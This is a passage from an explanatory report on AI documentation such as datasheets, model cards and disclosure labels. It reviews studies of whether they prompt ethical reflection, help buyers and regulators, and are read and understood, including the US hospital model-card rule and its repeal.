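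The most direct test of whether datasheets make people notice problems studied people who read datasheets rather than those who write them. Boyd described the experiment in a 2020 dissertation, *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, and it became a 2021 paper. Boyd gave 23 machine-learning engineers a fictional assignment from a chain of jewellery shops that wanted software to detect faces on its security cameras, and later to recognise repeat offenders and "suspicious behavior". The engineers received 171 sample photographs, chosen so that about 71% appeared to show men and 89% white people. A model trained on such data could easily make more mistakes with everyone else.

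Eleven of the engineers, chosen at random, also received a datasheet. It disclosed that the photographs came from a website with mostly white and male users, and that the people in them might not have agreed to their publication. All 23 engineers then spent about 25 minutes thinking aloud as they planned how to do the assignment.

Ten of the eleven engineers given the datasheet opened it, more than Boyd had expected. Seven of the eleven (64%) raised an ethical problem without prompting, compared with four of the twelve engineers who had no datasheet (33%). Four of those seven first raised one while reading the datasheet. One engineer, who had been skipping sections with remarks such as "don't care", said "now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable" after reading that nobody had analysed how using the photographs might affect the people in them.

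The result is promising but far from conclusive. If the datasheet had made no difference, random assignment alone would have produced a gap at least this large in its favour about 15% of the time. The study took place in July 2020, when protests over the killing of George Floyd had put race and policing in the news, and eight of the participants were students.

The interviews afterwards complicate the result further, because all twelve engineers without a datasheet eventually mentioned at least one ethical problem, five of them only when Boyd asked directly. They evidently knew about such problems but may not have considered them part of the job. Boyd suggests that simply asking engineers about ethics could therefore achieve a lot, which would take much less effort than completing a form with over fifty questions. But Boyd warns that if the same question comes up at every meeting, people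 may get into the habit of answering "no".

Noticing a problem also doesn't guarantee a better decision about it. All four engineers who considered replacing the photographs with a different dataset had the datasheet, which is mildly encouraging. Less sensibly, one engineer without a datasheet planned to darken the skin in existing photographs of white people, and another, who had one, considered the same idea before realising that facial features differ too. Winecoff and Bogen note that engineers in both groups struggled to turn their concerns into concrete plans.

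Boyd's engineers read a frank datasheet that Boyd had written. Nunes, Barbosa and colleagues (2024) studied developers who wrote the documentation themselves. In *Using Model Cards for ethical reflection on machine learning models*, they asked eight developers from academic laboratories to fill in a model card for an imaginary system that scored either loan applicants or university applicants. The developers again thought aloud.

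The developers talked about many ethical problems but wrote few of them on the cards. The researchers counted 14 spoken remarks about unwanted consequences and two written ones. They counted nine spoken remarks about people the system might affect and no written ones. One developer told the interviewer that using applicants' ages did not seem fair, yet left age in the card's list of variables without mentioning any problem. Afterwards, all eight developers said they had left out nothing relevant.

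Nunes and colleagues suggest that the developers may have found the card unsuitable for such remarks, or been reluctant to commit themselves in writing. Either way, filling in a card might help its writer without helping its readers. Even how much the card helped the writers reflect is unclear, because the researchers gave everyone a summary of ethical principles beforehand and had no group working without a documentation tool.

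Software can remind developers to write more documentation. In *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (2022), Bhat, Coursey and colleagues present DocML, a tool that places a model card next to the notebook where a data scientist writes code. It shows the standard headings with explanations and good examples, and warns the user about empty sections when the card is ready to export. Sixteen data scientists each received two notebooks with poor model cards, chose or built a model, and updated its documentation. Half, chosen at random, had DocML.

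Three of the eight people with DocML added ethical considerations, and none of the eight without it did. This is weak evidence that the tool made the difference, because three people picked at random from the sixteen would all come from the DocML group one time in ten. The tool seemed to help people keep their records consistent. Six of the eight people without it corrected the model card but left conflicting notes in the notebook, while six of the eight with it avoided this.

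However, DocML did not help participants correct mistakes. Bhat and colleagues had planted three errors in the original card, for a total of 24 across the participants in each group. The group with the tool corrected nine, and the group without it corrected ten. Reminders to fill in missing sections evidently do little to make people check the completed ones. The researchers also caution that both groups had just learned about model cards, so the experiment is weak evidence of whether such reminders would work in an ordinary job.

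Studies inside companies better reflect ordinary work, and their findings are less encouraging. *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* reports interviews with 14 practitioners at one large technology company, who also answered datasheet questions. They did not connect the questions with their ethical purpose, and often had trouble working out what someone unfamiliar with their dataset would need to know. They wanted to automate as much of the work as possible, which Gebru and colleagues had hoped to avoid. Software can't easily explain why a team chose one data source over another.

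Many developers have little reason to write good documentation. According to Winecoff and Bogen, companies rarely make it a priority unless a regulator or client asks for it, and employees believe it helps their chances of promotion less than building products does. The people who write documentation often do not benefit from it. When time is short, they may leave questions blank or copy answers from another system's document. Some reconstruct the details from memory after the work is done.

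Documentation written late almost entirely defeats the first purpose. A developer who fills in a model card the day before release may discover a problem, but by then the company has bought the data, trained the model and promised customers a date. Even developers who object early may not be able to change anything. Winecoff and Bogen describe a study of one organisation whose staff recognised that racial identity is complicated. The organisation still sorted people into non-overlapping racial categories, because business demands largely determined what it recorded.

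### Giving buyers something to hold a vendor to

Expert buyers can use documentation in ways that most individuals can't. Suppose a hospital is considering the model from the earlier example, which is 94% accurate overall but performs much worse for group B. If the vendor's model card gives a separate figure for each group, the procurement team can ask competing vendors for the same breakdown and write a minimum accuracy for each group into the contract. If the system then falls short in a trial, the hospital can demand a repair or its money back. Patients benefit when the hospital does this, even though they couldn't do it themselves.

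The trial is essential because vendors' figures may not match performance in use. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites 2023 research by Jiang and others that found a significant gap between the performance providers claimed and what independent users got. It also argues that current model cards concentrate on how developers built a model and give too little help to organisations that want to evaluate and reuse it. If a vendor reports only an overall 94%, the hospital has no figure for group B to hold the vendor to.

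Some public agencies already use documentation when buying AI. In the GovAI Coalition, which includes government agencies and AI vendors, vendors describe their products on a standard form called an AI FactSheet. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) draws on 20 hours of interviews with people who submit or use these forms, including chief executives, data scientists and procurement officials. As the title suggests, vendors have good reason to treat the form as an advertisement, because they complete it while trying to win a contract. Interviews can show how both sides use the form, but not whether it led agencies to buy better systems.

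An institution can avoid this conflict of interest by writing the cards itself. *Institutional AI Sovereignty Through Gateway Architecture* (2025) describes how Fontys ICT, the computing school of a Dutch university, does this for AI models from outside providers. Staff use the cards to assess risks and decide who may have access to each model. Students see each model's costs, limitations and privacy implications when they choose one, which solves the problem of system cards that nobody sees at the right time. But Fontys still needs accurate information from the providers, since it cannot inspect how they trained a closed model. The school also acknowledges that information does not guarantee better decisions, and it has not yet tested whether its cards improve students' habits.

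Experts may also want shorter documents than developers suppose. Bogucka and colleagues compared their one-page impact assessment card with a full report in a study of 235 AI developers, compliance experts and members of the public. Each participant used one document to write an email supporting or opposing a proposed AI system, much as a compliance expert might write to an ethics committee. In all three groups, people with the card finished faster and wrote better emails. This is evidence that a short document can help with professional work, although a well-argued email can still recommend the wrong system.

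In organisations, one well-informed reader rarely makes a buying decision alone. Goerss, Byskov and colleagues (2026), in *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI*, interviewed 55 people involved with hospital AI in Denmark, Germany, Poland and Sweden. Doctors, managers, lawyers, data protection officers and the IT, finance and procurement departments could all take part in a purchase. Even people who had taken part often found the process hard to reconstruct, and hospitals sometimes left doctors out of the early stages to save the doctors' time. Introducing a system often took many months and could take more than a year.

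The interviews were not about model cards, but they suggest that the picture of a careful expert comparing documents is somewhat idealised. A card could give all these departments a common set of facts, but it could equally pass through six offices that each assume another has checked the accuracy figures. A US rule on model cards for health software has already led to a dispute over whether anyone reads them.

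People who do read documentation often treat it as a starting point. Winecoff and Bogen report that many AI practitioners only skim a document before arranging a meeting, and that designers often prefer to talk to the data scientists directly. A short, imperfect card may be good enough for colleagues who can ask its author questions. But many organisations now buy their AI from other firms and can't reach the people who built it, and for them such a card is much less adequate.

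The case still lacks a study that follows actual purchases. For example, researchers could have some agencies require model cards and others buy as usual, then compare how many systems each group had to withdraw. Until someone runs such a study, the claim that cards lead organisations to buy or deploy better systems will rest mainly on interviews and plausible reasoning.

### Leaving a record for regulators

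Documentation can also be useful years after the people involved in a purchase have left. Suppose a bank's AI system rejects a loan applicant in March, the bank replaces the system in June, and a regulator opens an investigation in September. If the bank has deleted the old system, nobody can test it. The regulator could still learn from a dated model card which version was in use, what its error rates were for different groups, and whether its developer had intended it for that kind of loan.

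Some facts about an AI system cannot be recovered by examining it, even while it still exists. Winecoff and Bogen's examples include how people labelled the training data and whether anyone carried out a legal or ethical review. They argue that records are especially important when auditors examine how a company makes its decisions, because testing the finished product doesn't reveal this. Legal audits therefore depend on records made at the time, and a card reconstructed from memory may make the process look tidier to a regulator than it was.

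Because regulators can use a record, companies also have a reason to keep it bland. Winecoff and Bogen suggest that employees may worry about creating a legal or public relations risk if an outsider sees a concern they wrote down. This would fit the Nunes study, in which developers discussed problems aloud but left them off the card, even though their systems were imaginary and they could not be sued over them. Developers building real systems for an employer would presumably be even more careful.

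Standard templates may also fail to answer the questions that regulators and campaigners have. For example, a charity will not learn from a list of training settings whether a welfare system might wrongly cut off someone's payments. Bogucka and colleagues summarise research by Kawakami and others on how documents such as datasheets serve regulators and civil society organisations. The research found that the technical details did not match the decisions these readers had to make, that the documents did not make the real-world consequences of AI risks clear enough, and that these readers had few opportunities to evaluate the documents.

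The EU's AI Act illustrates the mismatch. Bogucka and colleagues explain that it requires companies to document the effects of a specific use of AI. A use involves a purpose, a deployer, the people subject to it, a technical capability and the field it is used in. A model card describes a model, which can have many uses. For example, the same face-matching model could unlock a phone or pick suspects out of a crowd. Its accuracy on a standard test would be the same in both cases, but a phone owner it failed to recognize could type a passcode, whereas a person it wrongly matched to a suspect could be arrested.

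Developers sometimes omit ethical information that a model card could include. *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) identified 43 ethical requirements relevant to model documentation and examined ten cards, five from a group that earlier studies had praised and five from popular models on Hugging Face. Developers mostly emphasised what their models could do and how reliable they were, and tended to overlook fairness and users' control over their own decisions. Ten cards are too few to measure how common these omissions are.

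One possible remedy is to involve the affected people in writing the documents. Winecoff and Bogen describe a toolkit that Shen and others tested with Wikipedia communities, whose members used it to discuss the values and trade-offs behind AI systems. The researchers concluded that these discussions led to better-informed decisions about designing and deploying the systems. But Wikipedia's volunteers are used to settling disputes through long written discussions, and a company with a release date may be less willing to spend time on them.

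## The case that labels reassure without informing

A hospital can write a minimum accuracy for each group into a contract because it has trained staff and some bargaining power. Most people who come across an AI label have neither. Sceptics suspect that a label mainly makes these people feel informed, and that companies and lawmakers like labels partly because that feeling is so easy to produce.

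Sceptics make four independent arguments, about people's limited attention, their lack of power, the difference between a model and its use, and the sales value of a seal.

### People have better things to do than read labels

The broadest argument applies to all compulsory disclosure. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) searched the laws of California, Michigan and Illinois for rules that make one party give another a standard set of facts before a decision. They found several hundred, including rules for mortgage lenders, doctors, pawnbrokers and dog breeders. They also reviewed research on whether such rules work, and concluded that the rules generally fail to inform people or improve their decisions.

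Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that disclosure fails because it depends on too many steps. A lawmaker has to choose the right facts, a company has to present them clearly, and a reader has to notice, understand and apply them. A disclosure short enough to be read leaves out things that matter. Even if every disclosure were a sensible length, there would still be too many of them, which they call the accumulation problem. If an AI label takes three minutes to read properly, someone who uses twenty products with AI features would need an hour to read all the labels once, and more time whenever the vendors changed them. In *TMI?*, a review of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's later book, Bubb (2015) cites their evidence that employees typically spend less than an hour choosing their retirement plan investments.

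The argument assumes that people do not want to make most of these decisions carefully, so improving a label's layout would not be enough. In one study that Bubb mentions, half of the patients wanted their doctor to choose their treatment, and a clearer leaflet would not obviously change that.

Simpler labels also have limits. American lenders must state an annual percentage rate, a single figure for the yearly cost of a loan. It helps a borrower compare several thirty-year fixed-rate loans, but it doesn't help them decide whether lower monthly payments are worth a higher rate. Simple labels also tend to grow, because lawmakers have a reason to add a field after each new scandal.

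Ben-Shahar and Schneider think disclosure can do harm as well. American courts can strike an oppressive term from a contract, often because the company hid it. A company that can produce a signed form disclosing the term may get to keep it. An AI vendor might similarly try to defend itself by pointing to a sentence deep inside a system card. Disclosure can also widen inequality, because educated people benefit most from it while everyone pays for it through higher prices.

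Ben-Shahar (2014) later wrote that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". The 2010 paper is less absolute, and gives the Los Angeles restaurant grades as an example of how very simple information can sometimes help. The evidence that those grades reduced illness has since weakened.

Bubb agrees that many disclosure rules deserve repeal, but thinks governments should judge each one on its own evidence. After Starbucks posted calorie counts, for example, the average purchase contained 6% fewer calories. Customers' knowledge of the counts did not measurably improve, but more of them named calories, health or nutrition as important to their choice. The label seems to have worked as a reminder, so low comprehension alone does not prove that a label is useless. The drop in calories doesn't show that customers chose better, though, since some may have had good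 reason to want a larger drink.

The best reply is that people don't have to read labels if somebody competent reads them for them. Ben-Shahar and Schneider come close to saying this themselves when they observe that people facing a hard choice look for advice rather than data, and they approve of product reviewers and restaurant guides. Reviewers of AI products need data, and documentation is an obvious source.

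This reply works only if such readers exist and the documents contain what they need to know. *Transparent to whom?* argues that nobody can hold algorithms accountable without a critical audience. Brooks, Huang and Mace, in *AI Model Cards for a Policy Audience*, propose plain-language cards for policymakers, who could act as that audience, but their own example shows that a card may leave out important information. A 2023 study found child sexual abuse material in LAION, a huge public collection of captioned images. In 2024, the card for a model trained on LAION data still contained only a warning about "strongly discomforting and disturbing content". Outside researchers were able to find the abuse material by examining the images because the collection was public, but most companies do not publish their training data.

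To refute Ben-Shahar and Schneider, a researcher would have to show that a compulsory AI label led ordinary people to make better choices without expert help, and that it still did so years later, when they had many other labels to read.

### Seeing a problem does not give anyone the power to fix it

Suppose a rejected job applicant from group B reads in a model card that the employer's screening program is wrong about 24% of people in that group. The applicant understands the figure but cannot choose a different program or make the employer replace it, and may never find out whether the rejection was one of the mistakes.

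In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford (2018) make the general version of this argument. They trace the idea that seeing inside a system lets people govern it, and list ten ways it falls short. One is that exposure changes little when the exposed party can ignore it. Their example is data brokers, companies that trade in personal information and have so far withstood calls for openness. Another is that an organisation can hide an important fact by publishing it among thousands of unimportant ones.

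Full access does not guarantee understanding either. When Google's photo app labelled Black people as gorillas, engineers with complete access to the system could not say exactly where the fault lay. Ananny and Crawford also note that a system changes as it learns from new data and as its users change, so a description of its code covers only one moment. They recommend looking "across" a system, at the people, institutions and habits around the software, as well as inside it.

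The argument about understanding is stronger against publishing source code than against model cards, because a card can report that a model fails for 24% of group B without explaining why, just as a medicine leaflet can list side effects without explaining the chemistry. The argument about power is harder to answer. Its premise is that information achieves nothing unless somebody can act on it, and a label does not give anyone that ability. A contract or a law can, which is why the hospital is in a better position than the job applicant.

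Laws that require disclosure do not always inform people. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data, including whether it contains personal information. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that people can learn from this summary that a model was trained on somebody's personal data, but not whether it was trained on theirs. To find out, they would need to query the training data for a particular document, and no current policy requires developers to allow this. AB 2013 also names no agency to enforce it.

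Ananny and Crawford's argument would be weaker if publication alone regularly led developers to fix problems. Researchers could test this by checking whether gaps in error rates between groups shrank faster at developers that had to publish each group's rate, but faced no penalty for a bad one, than at companies that published nothing. Embarrassment might lead some developers to narrow the gaps, but a company that sells to employers has less reason to be embarrassed in front of job applicants, who are not its customers.

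### A model has no single level of safety

Even a powerful and well-informed reader may wrongly expect a label to show whether a model is safe. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that, with few exceptions, nobody can judge a model's safety without specifying where and how people will use it.

Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal uses an email to trick someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may be an ordinary reminder about a deadline, because the harmful content is in the web page or file, which the model writing the email never receives. A developer could prevent the model from writing phishing emails only by preventing it from writing emails at all. Similarly, a model has no way to determine whether an essay question is somebody's homework. Even a model that produced only true statements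 could be used for propaganda, by summarising true stories that become misleading in another context.

The argument depends on the premise that the facts that make an output harmful lie outside the model. If that is right, "safe" on a model's label has no definite meaning. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes a similar view in traditional safety engineering, which assesses a system in its context of use. For a self-driving car, that context includes road layout, speed limits and weather. The premise also fits Anthropic's Fable and Mythos, which differ only in their safeguards.

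Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is mainly about misuse, though, and they say the argument applies less strongly to bias and accidents. They accept that some content, such as sexual images of children, is harmful whatever anyone does with it. They also think it makes sense to study models when the worry is that people will rely on wrong legal or medical advice. Their argument is therefore fairly weak against a label that reports how often a model gives wrong medical answers. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful.

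A model's capabilities also carry over between settings better than its safety does. If a model can't find security flaws even with good tools and expert prompting, it is unlikely to find them when another company uses it. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want testers to give early warning of what attackers could do with the newest models. A model's label could reasonably include that warning, but not a general assurance of safety.

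Another reply is to label the use instead of the model. Bogucka and colleagues describe Hupont and others' proposal for "use cards", which list a system's intended use and the people it affects. Their own impact assessment card also gives the system's risk level under the EU's AI Act. These formats distinguish unlocking a phone from picking suspects out of a crowd, but they require many more documents. If 200 organisations each put the same model to three uses, they need 600 use cards instead of one model card. Deployers would have to write most of them, because the developer does not know enough about each setting.

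Use cards help much less with deliberate misuse, the essay's main subject, because a criminal who uses a model for phishing will not fill one in.

Researchers could test Narayanan and Kapoor's claim by ranking several models by the safety scores on their labels, then recording the harm each model causes in settings such as schools, hospitals and banks. The scores would measure something real about the models if the order stayed much the same everywhere, but the claim would be right if the order kept changing.

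### A seal is good for sales

The last argument is that companies have a reason to want a label regardless of what it certifies. *Understanding U.S. Users' Security and Privacy Transparency Needs for Consumer-Facing Generative AI* (2026) cites earlier research in which well-designed labels made consumers more willing to adopt or buy products that protect privacy and security. This effect is good if the products deserve it, but the prospect of more sales can also attract companies whose products don't.

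Suppose a seal earns a company an extra $300,000 before costs, and buyers can't tell a demanding seal from an easy one. Meeting the demanding standard costs $200,000, and meeting the easy one costs $20,000. The company gains $100,000 from the demanding seal and $280,000 from the easy one, so it chooses the easy one. Certifiers that compete for fees may be lenient to win business, as the exhaust-testing garages were.

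Detailed notices may hurt a publisher's business more than short ones. *Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?* (2026), a position paper about notices that tell news readers where AI was used, reports that people who saw a detailed notice trusted the news less than people who saw a single line. The single line did not lower trust compared with no notice. A publisher that cares mainly about its reputation would choose the single line. The paper warns that if readers take the mere presence of a notice as proof of openness, notices could become "dark patterns", designs that manipulate the people who use them.

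This argument depends on buyers rewarding the seal itself rather than the standard behind it. The research on privacy and security labels does not establish that, because it covered well-designed labels. Experiments on seals and trust can test it by putting a demanding seal and one with no real standard behind it on the same product. If buyers paid more only for the demanding seal, the argument would fail, because sellers would no longer have a reason to buy an easy one.

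The usual remedy is to make the label compulsory and specify what it must include, so that companies cannot leave out whatever looks bad. Bubb reports, for example, that producers of high-fat salad dressing typically left off the nutrition label while it was voluntary, and that sales of the fattiest dressings fell significantly after it became mandatory.

A label with standard fields can still contain false information. Shen and colleagues report that in 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took random samples of food and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later stopped random sampling, and from 1998 to 2008 it obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. A laboratory can at least measure the vitamins in juice, but nobody can find out by testing a finished model whether its developer had permission to use the training data.

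### What sceptics want instead

Ben-Shahar and Schneider doubt that any single replacement for disclosure could suit so many different problems. They suggest advice, sensible default options and, where a choice is likely to end in disaster, a ban. In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (2015) they urge policymakers to work out which problems need real regulation and what kind would help. For AI, the main candidates are minimum standards, liability and approval before sale.

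A minimum standard protects people who never read labels. If a regulator required 90% accuracy for every group, the model that fails so often for group B could not be sold. Bubb argues that such rules often work better than labels when experts know what is best for nearly everyone, and that the rules' effects are easier to predict. When the US government revised the fuel-economy labels on cars, it admitted that it might not know how they would change purchases until they were in use, but it could estimate the effect of its fuel-economy standards in advance. The drawback is that one rule has to fit every case, and a model too inaccurate for a hospital may be adequate for sorting holiday photographs.

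Inspectors still need documentation to apply standards. They have to know what a system is for before deciding which standard applies. Shen and colleagues also point out that test scores mean little if the developer trained the model on the test questions. Inspectors may need records of the training data to rule that out.

Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes, which gives it a reason to prevent harm even if its customers are careless. But liability is hard to apply to misuse. If a criminal uses a model to write a phishing email, a court could blame the criminal, the developer, the company hosting the model or the email provider. Narayanan and Kapoor say that nobody yet understands well how to divide the responsibility. They suspect that people like to treat safety as a property of models because that would make the question easy, since a developer would be liable only if its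 guarantee failed.

Documentation can also give people who sue a developer evidence of what it knew and did, so developers have a reason to write less. Shen and colleagues explain that a developer that fully describes its training data under California's AB 2013 may invite a copyright or privacy lawsuit, while the penalties for failing to disclose are at most $2,500 per violation. A rational company might prefer the penalty to the risk of a lawsuit.

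Approval before sale depends most of all on documentation. To decide whether a product may be sold, a regulator needs to see the developer's test results, the product's intended uses and the plans for dealing with failures. Unlike an ordinary buyer, the regulator can demand the underlying data and refuse approval until it arrives. However, *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (Korzekwa, 2023) argues that many proposed policies ignore the technical and strategic realities of building powerful AI safely. One gap is that a rule about sales would not cover a system that a company uses only internally.

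All three alternatives therefore fit Winecoff and Bogen's description of documentation as a "building block" for audits and compliance. They replace the public label with a file for an inspector, a court or a regulator, who can punish a company for lying in it.

Some protections don't depend on a model's documentation. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the best defences against phishing are email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses, which work whether a person or a model wrote the message. But the rest of society has to pay for many such defences, while the developer keeps the profits from the model.

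## Whether people read the labels and understand them

Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument implies that most people will never open a compulsory AI label. The United States has come close to testing this by requiring makers of hospital software, since January 2025, to supply a kind of model card with their predictive tools. It is about to drop the requirement, partly on the grounds that clinicians rarely looked at the cards.

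### Model cards in American hospitals

The requirement belongs to a certification programme for electronic health records, the software that holds patients' charts. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services, runs the programme. Participation is voluntary, but vendors have a strong reason to get certified because hospitals rely on certified software to join some Medicare programmes. According to CM Law Library Blog's *HHS "HTI-1" Final Rule Addresses Artificial Intelligence & Information Sharing* (2023), certified software supports care by over 96% of US hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians.

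In December 2023, ONC finalised the HTI-1 rule, which The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) describes as the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified health records. It applies to tools such as alerts that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and scores for a patient's risk of readmission soon after discharge. For each such tool in its certified software, a vendor must supply 31 facts, called "source attributes". Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises them: who built and funded the tool, its purpose, which patients it suits, its known risks, its training data, its validation results and how the vendor will maintain it. Vendors must also manage the tool's risks and keep the information current.

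A second rule, HTI-5, which ONC released on 26 October, ends these duties from 28 December 2026. In December 2025, ONC had proposed to remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, but Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* that the final rule removes only 14 and revises seven. The final rule still drops model cards, as ONC had proposed.

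Nonalgorithmic reports that ONC justified that decision by saying that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that the cost of complying discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration and for a federal rule against discrimination. An investment newsletter by Gayed (2026), *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34*, adds that ONC had seen no benefits large enough to justify the cost. ONC expects all of HTI-5 to save $1.55 billion, but that total covers every criterion ONC cut or revised, so it doesn't show what the cards alone cost.

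Clinicians plausibly seldom opened the cards. A sepsis alert appears when a nurse is caring for a sick patient, and the card describes the tool in general rather than that patient. The card also stays the same from one alert to the next, so a nurse who had read it carefully would have little reason to open it again. Low use at the bedside could therefore mean that the card is useless, or that it is useful but people only need to read it once.

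Many people who commented on the proposal thought ONC was counting the wrong readers. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority opposed removing the cards, and that some said the cards' real readers were the hospital teams responsible for governance, procurement and safety. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 clinicians and a committee of eight that approves AI tools. If all eight read every card and no clinician opens one, fewer than 1% of the possible readers have used the cards, but the committee has still checked every tool the clinicians use.

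The design of HTI-1 gives this reply some support. Healthcare Dive reported in 2023 that vendors would have to open the information to "a limited set of identified users", which suggests that not every nurse was expected to read it. The length of the card also supports the reply, since a hospital with 40 predictive tools would have 1,240 entries to consider. A committee could manage that by reviewing the tools one at a time, but someone working a night shift could not.

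However, the commenters' evidence is not strong either. WEDI, a health data exchange industry group, wrote that it had heard from physicians who found the requirement valuable. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the source attributes to a nutrition label. Neither remark shows that a committee rejected a bad tool after reading its card. In their European interviews, Goerss and colleagues found that hospital staff often could not reconstruct how their own organisation had bought an AI system, so it would be unwise to assume that anyone there studied the cards.

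Usage records could settle much of this if they separated committee members from bedside staff and covered the weeks before a hospital switched a tool on. Even then, HTI-1 would be a poor experiment because it applied to all certified software at once, leaving no similar hospitals without cards for comparison. ONC also proposed to end the requirement less than a year after it took effect, so hospitals that buy such tools every few years may not have bought any with the cards available.

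ONC had also proposed removing all 13 privacy and security criteria, but it dropped that plan after most commenters objected. According to Gayed, healthcare providers feared they would have to check for themselves that products had the required features. Small and rural providers were the most worried because they have the least power to negotiate for these features in contracts. Gayed sees no inconsistency in keeping standards for security, which buyers can't easily verify, while letting vendors decide how to explain their AI. But buyers can't easily verify a model's training data either. A rural hospital that lacks the power to negotiate for security features will probably also struggle to get 31 facts about a sepsis alert from a vendor.

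From 28 December, a hospital that wants those facts will have to ask for them. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase agreements and to require them again with every model update. It also notes that many of these tools fall outside the Food and Drug Administration's review of medical devices, so the FDA, to which ONC had pointed, will never examine them. In its comment on the proposal, the American College of Physicians (2026) had suggested that if the existing scheme needed refining, ONC could replace it with one that varied with the tool's risk and that physicians helped design.

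### What clinicians and patients want to know

Clinicians who ignore a model card during a shift may still want its information at another time. In *Hello AI*, Cai, Winter and colleagues (2019) interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them an AI system's predictions about prostate cancer. Besides an explanation of each prediction, the pathologists wanted to know from the start what the system was good and bad at, what its designers had optimised it for, and what the researchers call its "subjective point-of-view". Pathologists can disagree about a borderline sample, so it helps to know whether a colleague tends to be severe or lenient. The participants compared learning about the AI system to getting to know a colleague they might ask for a second opinion.

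Some of this appears among the 31 source attributes, including the tool's purpose and its known limits. The system's leanings on borderline cases are harder to fit into a standard field, and a list of training data does not reveal them. The pathologists wanted the information when they were first introduced to the system, so counting how often clinicians open a card while treating patients would miss when they are most likely to want it. A hospital could present the same facts in a short training session, and clinicians would never need to open the card.

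Clinicians also need to know whether a tool suits their own patients. In its comment on HTI-5, the Minnesota Department of Health warned that without facts such as the make-up of the training data, providers may be unable to judge how well or how fairly a model will work in their "local context". The clinic in the earlier example has this problem, because it cannot work out the tool's accuracy for its own patients from a single figure of 94%.

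Patients seem to want something simpler, at least to begin with. Platt, Nong and colleagues (2024), in *Public Attitudes Toward Notification of Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, surveyed about 2,000 American adults. Roughly 63% gave the strongest available answer when asked whether being notified of AI use in their care was important to them, and only about 5% said it was not. But a notice that a hospital uses AI contains much less than a label, and a person can want the notice without wanting to read about validation data. Surveys like this one measure what people say they want, which is weak evidence of what they would read and no evidence of what they would understand.

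### Finding a label clear and understanding it

Most studies of AI labels ask readers whether a label is clear, which is easier than testing whether they understood it. For example, in the experiment with short and long model cards that Bogucka and colleagues describe, non-experts rated the short card as more understandable (Bracamonte, Pape and colleagues, 2023, *Effectiveness and Information Quality Perception of an AI Model Card*).

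Ratings of this kind favour short labels, even if readers learn less from them about how the model performs. For the model in the earlier example, one label might give only the overall accuracy of 94%, while another adds the separate figures for groups A and B, with margins of error. Most people would probably call the first label clearer because it contains one number. But if asked how many mistakes to expect among 100 people from group B, many readers of that label would say six. The correct answer is 24, which only readers of the second label could work out.

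Interviews can uncover misreadings that ratings don't show. In *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues compared ordinary model cards with interactive ones, which let readers explore the documentation and try the model. They showed different versions to 30 people, first to experts in machine learning, language technology and AI ethics, then to analysts who use such models at work but have no formal training in how they function. Participants thought aloud as they went through the cards.

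Crisan and colleagues concluded that careful design and interaction can help non-experts find their way around a model, and that plain language, visual cues and warnings make even the non-interactive parts of a card more accessible. With an interactive card, an analyst who reads that a model struggles with sarcasm can check the claim by typing in a sarcastic sentence. The study produced themes from interviews rather than scores, so it is a good source of ideas for designing a card but can't establish how much more people understood with the interactive version.

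In a smaller study at Hugging Face for the *Model Card Guidebook* (2022), Ozoani, Gerchick and Mitchell asked a handful of people, including engineers, a lawyer and an executive assistant, what they wanted from a model card and what they thought of three designs. One was an interactive card by Nazneen Rajani, who was also one of the researchers in the Crisan study. Most participants found it overwhelming, although a few liked it very much. The participants found a fairly conventional card concise and readable. They most often wanted to know what task the model was for, and they also asked about its training and how to run it.

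The two results do not necessarily conflict. Crisan and colleagues watched people work through the cards in long interviews, with no other task to do. People who give a quick opinion of a page may judge it by how much is on it. Both studies recorded readers' reactions, but neither tested their understanding with questions that had right answers.

Fischer and colleagues interviewed practitioners about graded labels. The interviewees liked the labels' simplicity, thought them easier to understand than other ways of reporting the same results, and expected them to be useful to managers and other non-technical decision-makers. These are again opinions about clarity, and some are about what other people would find clear. An engineer who already knows what the letters stand for is not well placed to judge whether a manager would understand them. The interviews also revealed some misunderstandings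 of the labels, which is a reason to be cautious about the favourable opinions.

The study of the one-page impact assessment card came closer to measuring understanding, because its researchers judged emails that participants had written with the card's help. But writing a good email also takes other skills. The direct tests of understanding are in studies of the labels that AI labels imitate.

Rothman, Housam and colleagues tested 200 patients at a primary care clinic on American nutrition labels in *Patient Understanding of Food Labels* (2006). The patients answered 69% of the questions correctly, but only 32% could work out how much carbohydrate was in a bottle of soda that held two and a half servings. The label gave the carbohydrate per serving and the number of servings, but patients had to notice that the bottle held more than one serving and multiply the two numbers.

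Americans had seen these labels on their groceries for more than a decade, and everyone buys food. AI labels are new and describe something much less familiar. They can also require harder arithmetic than the soda bottle label did. A clinic that wants to predict a model's accuracy for its own patients has to average the model's accuracy for each group, weighted by that group's share of the patients. A web page could calculate this after the reader typed in the shares, which would be a more useful interaction than a chart that changes colour.

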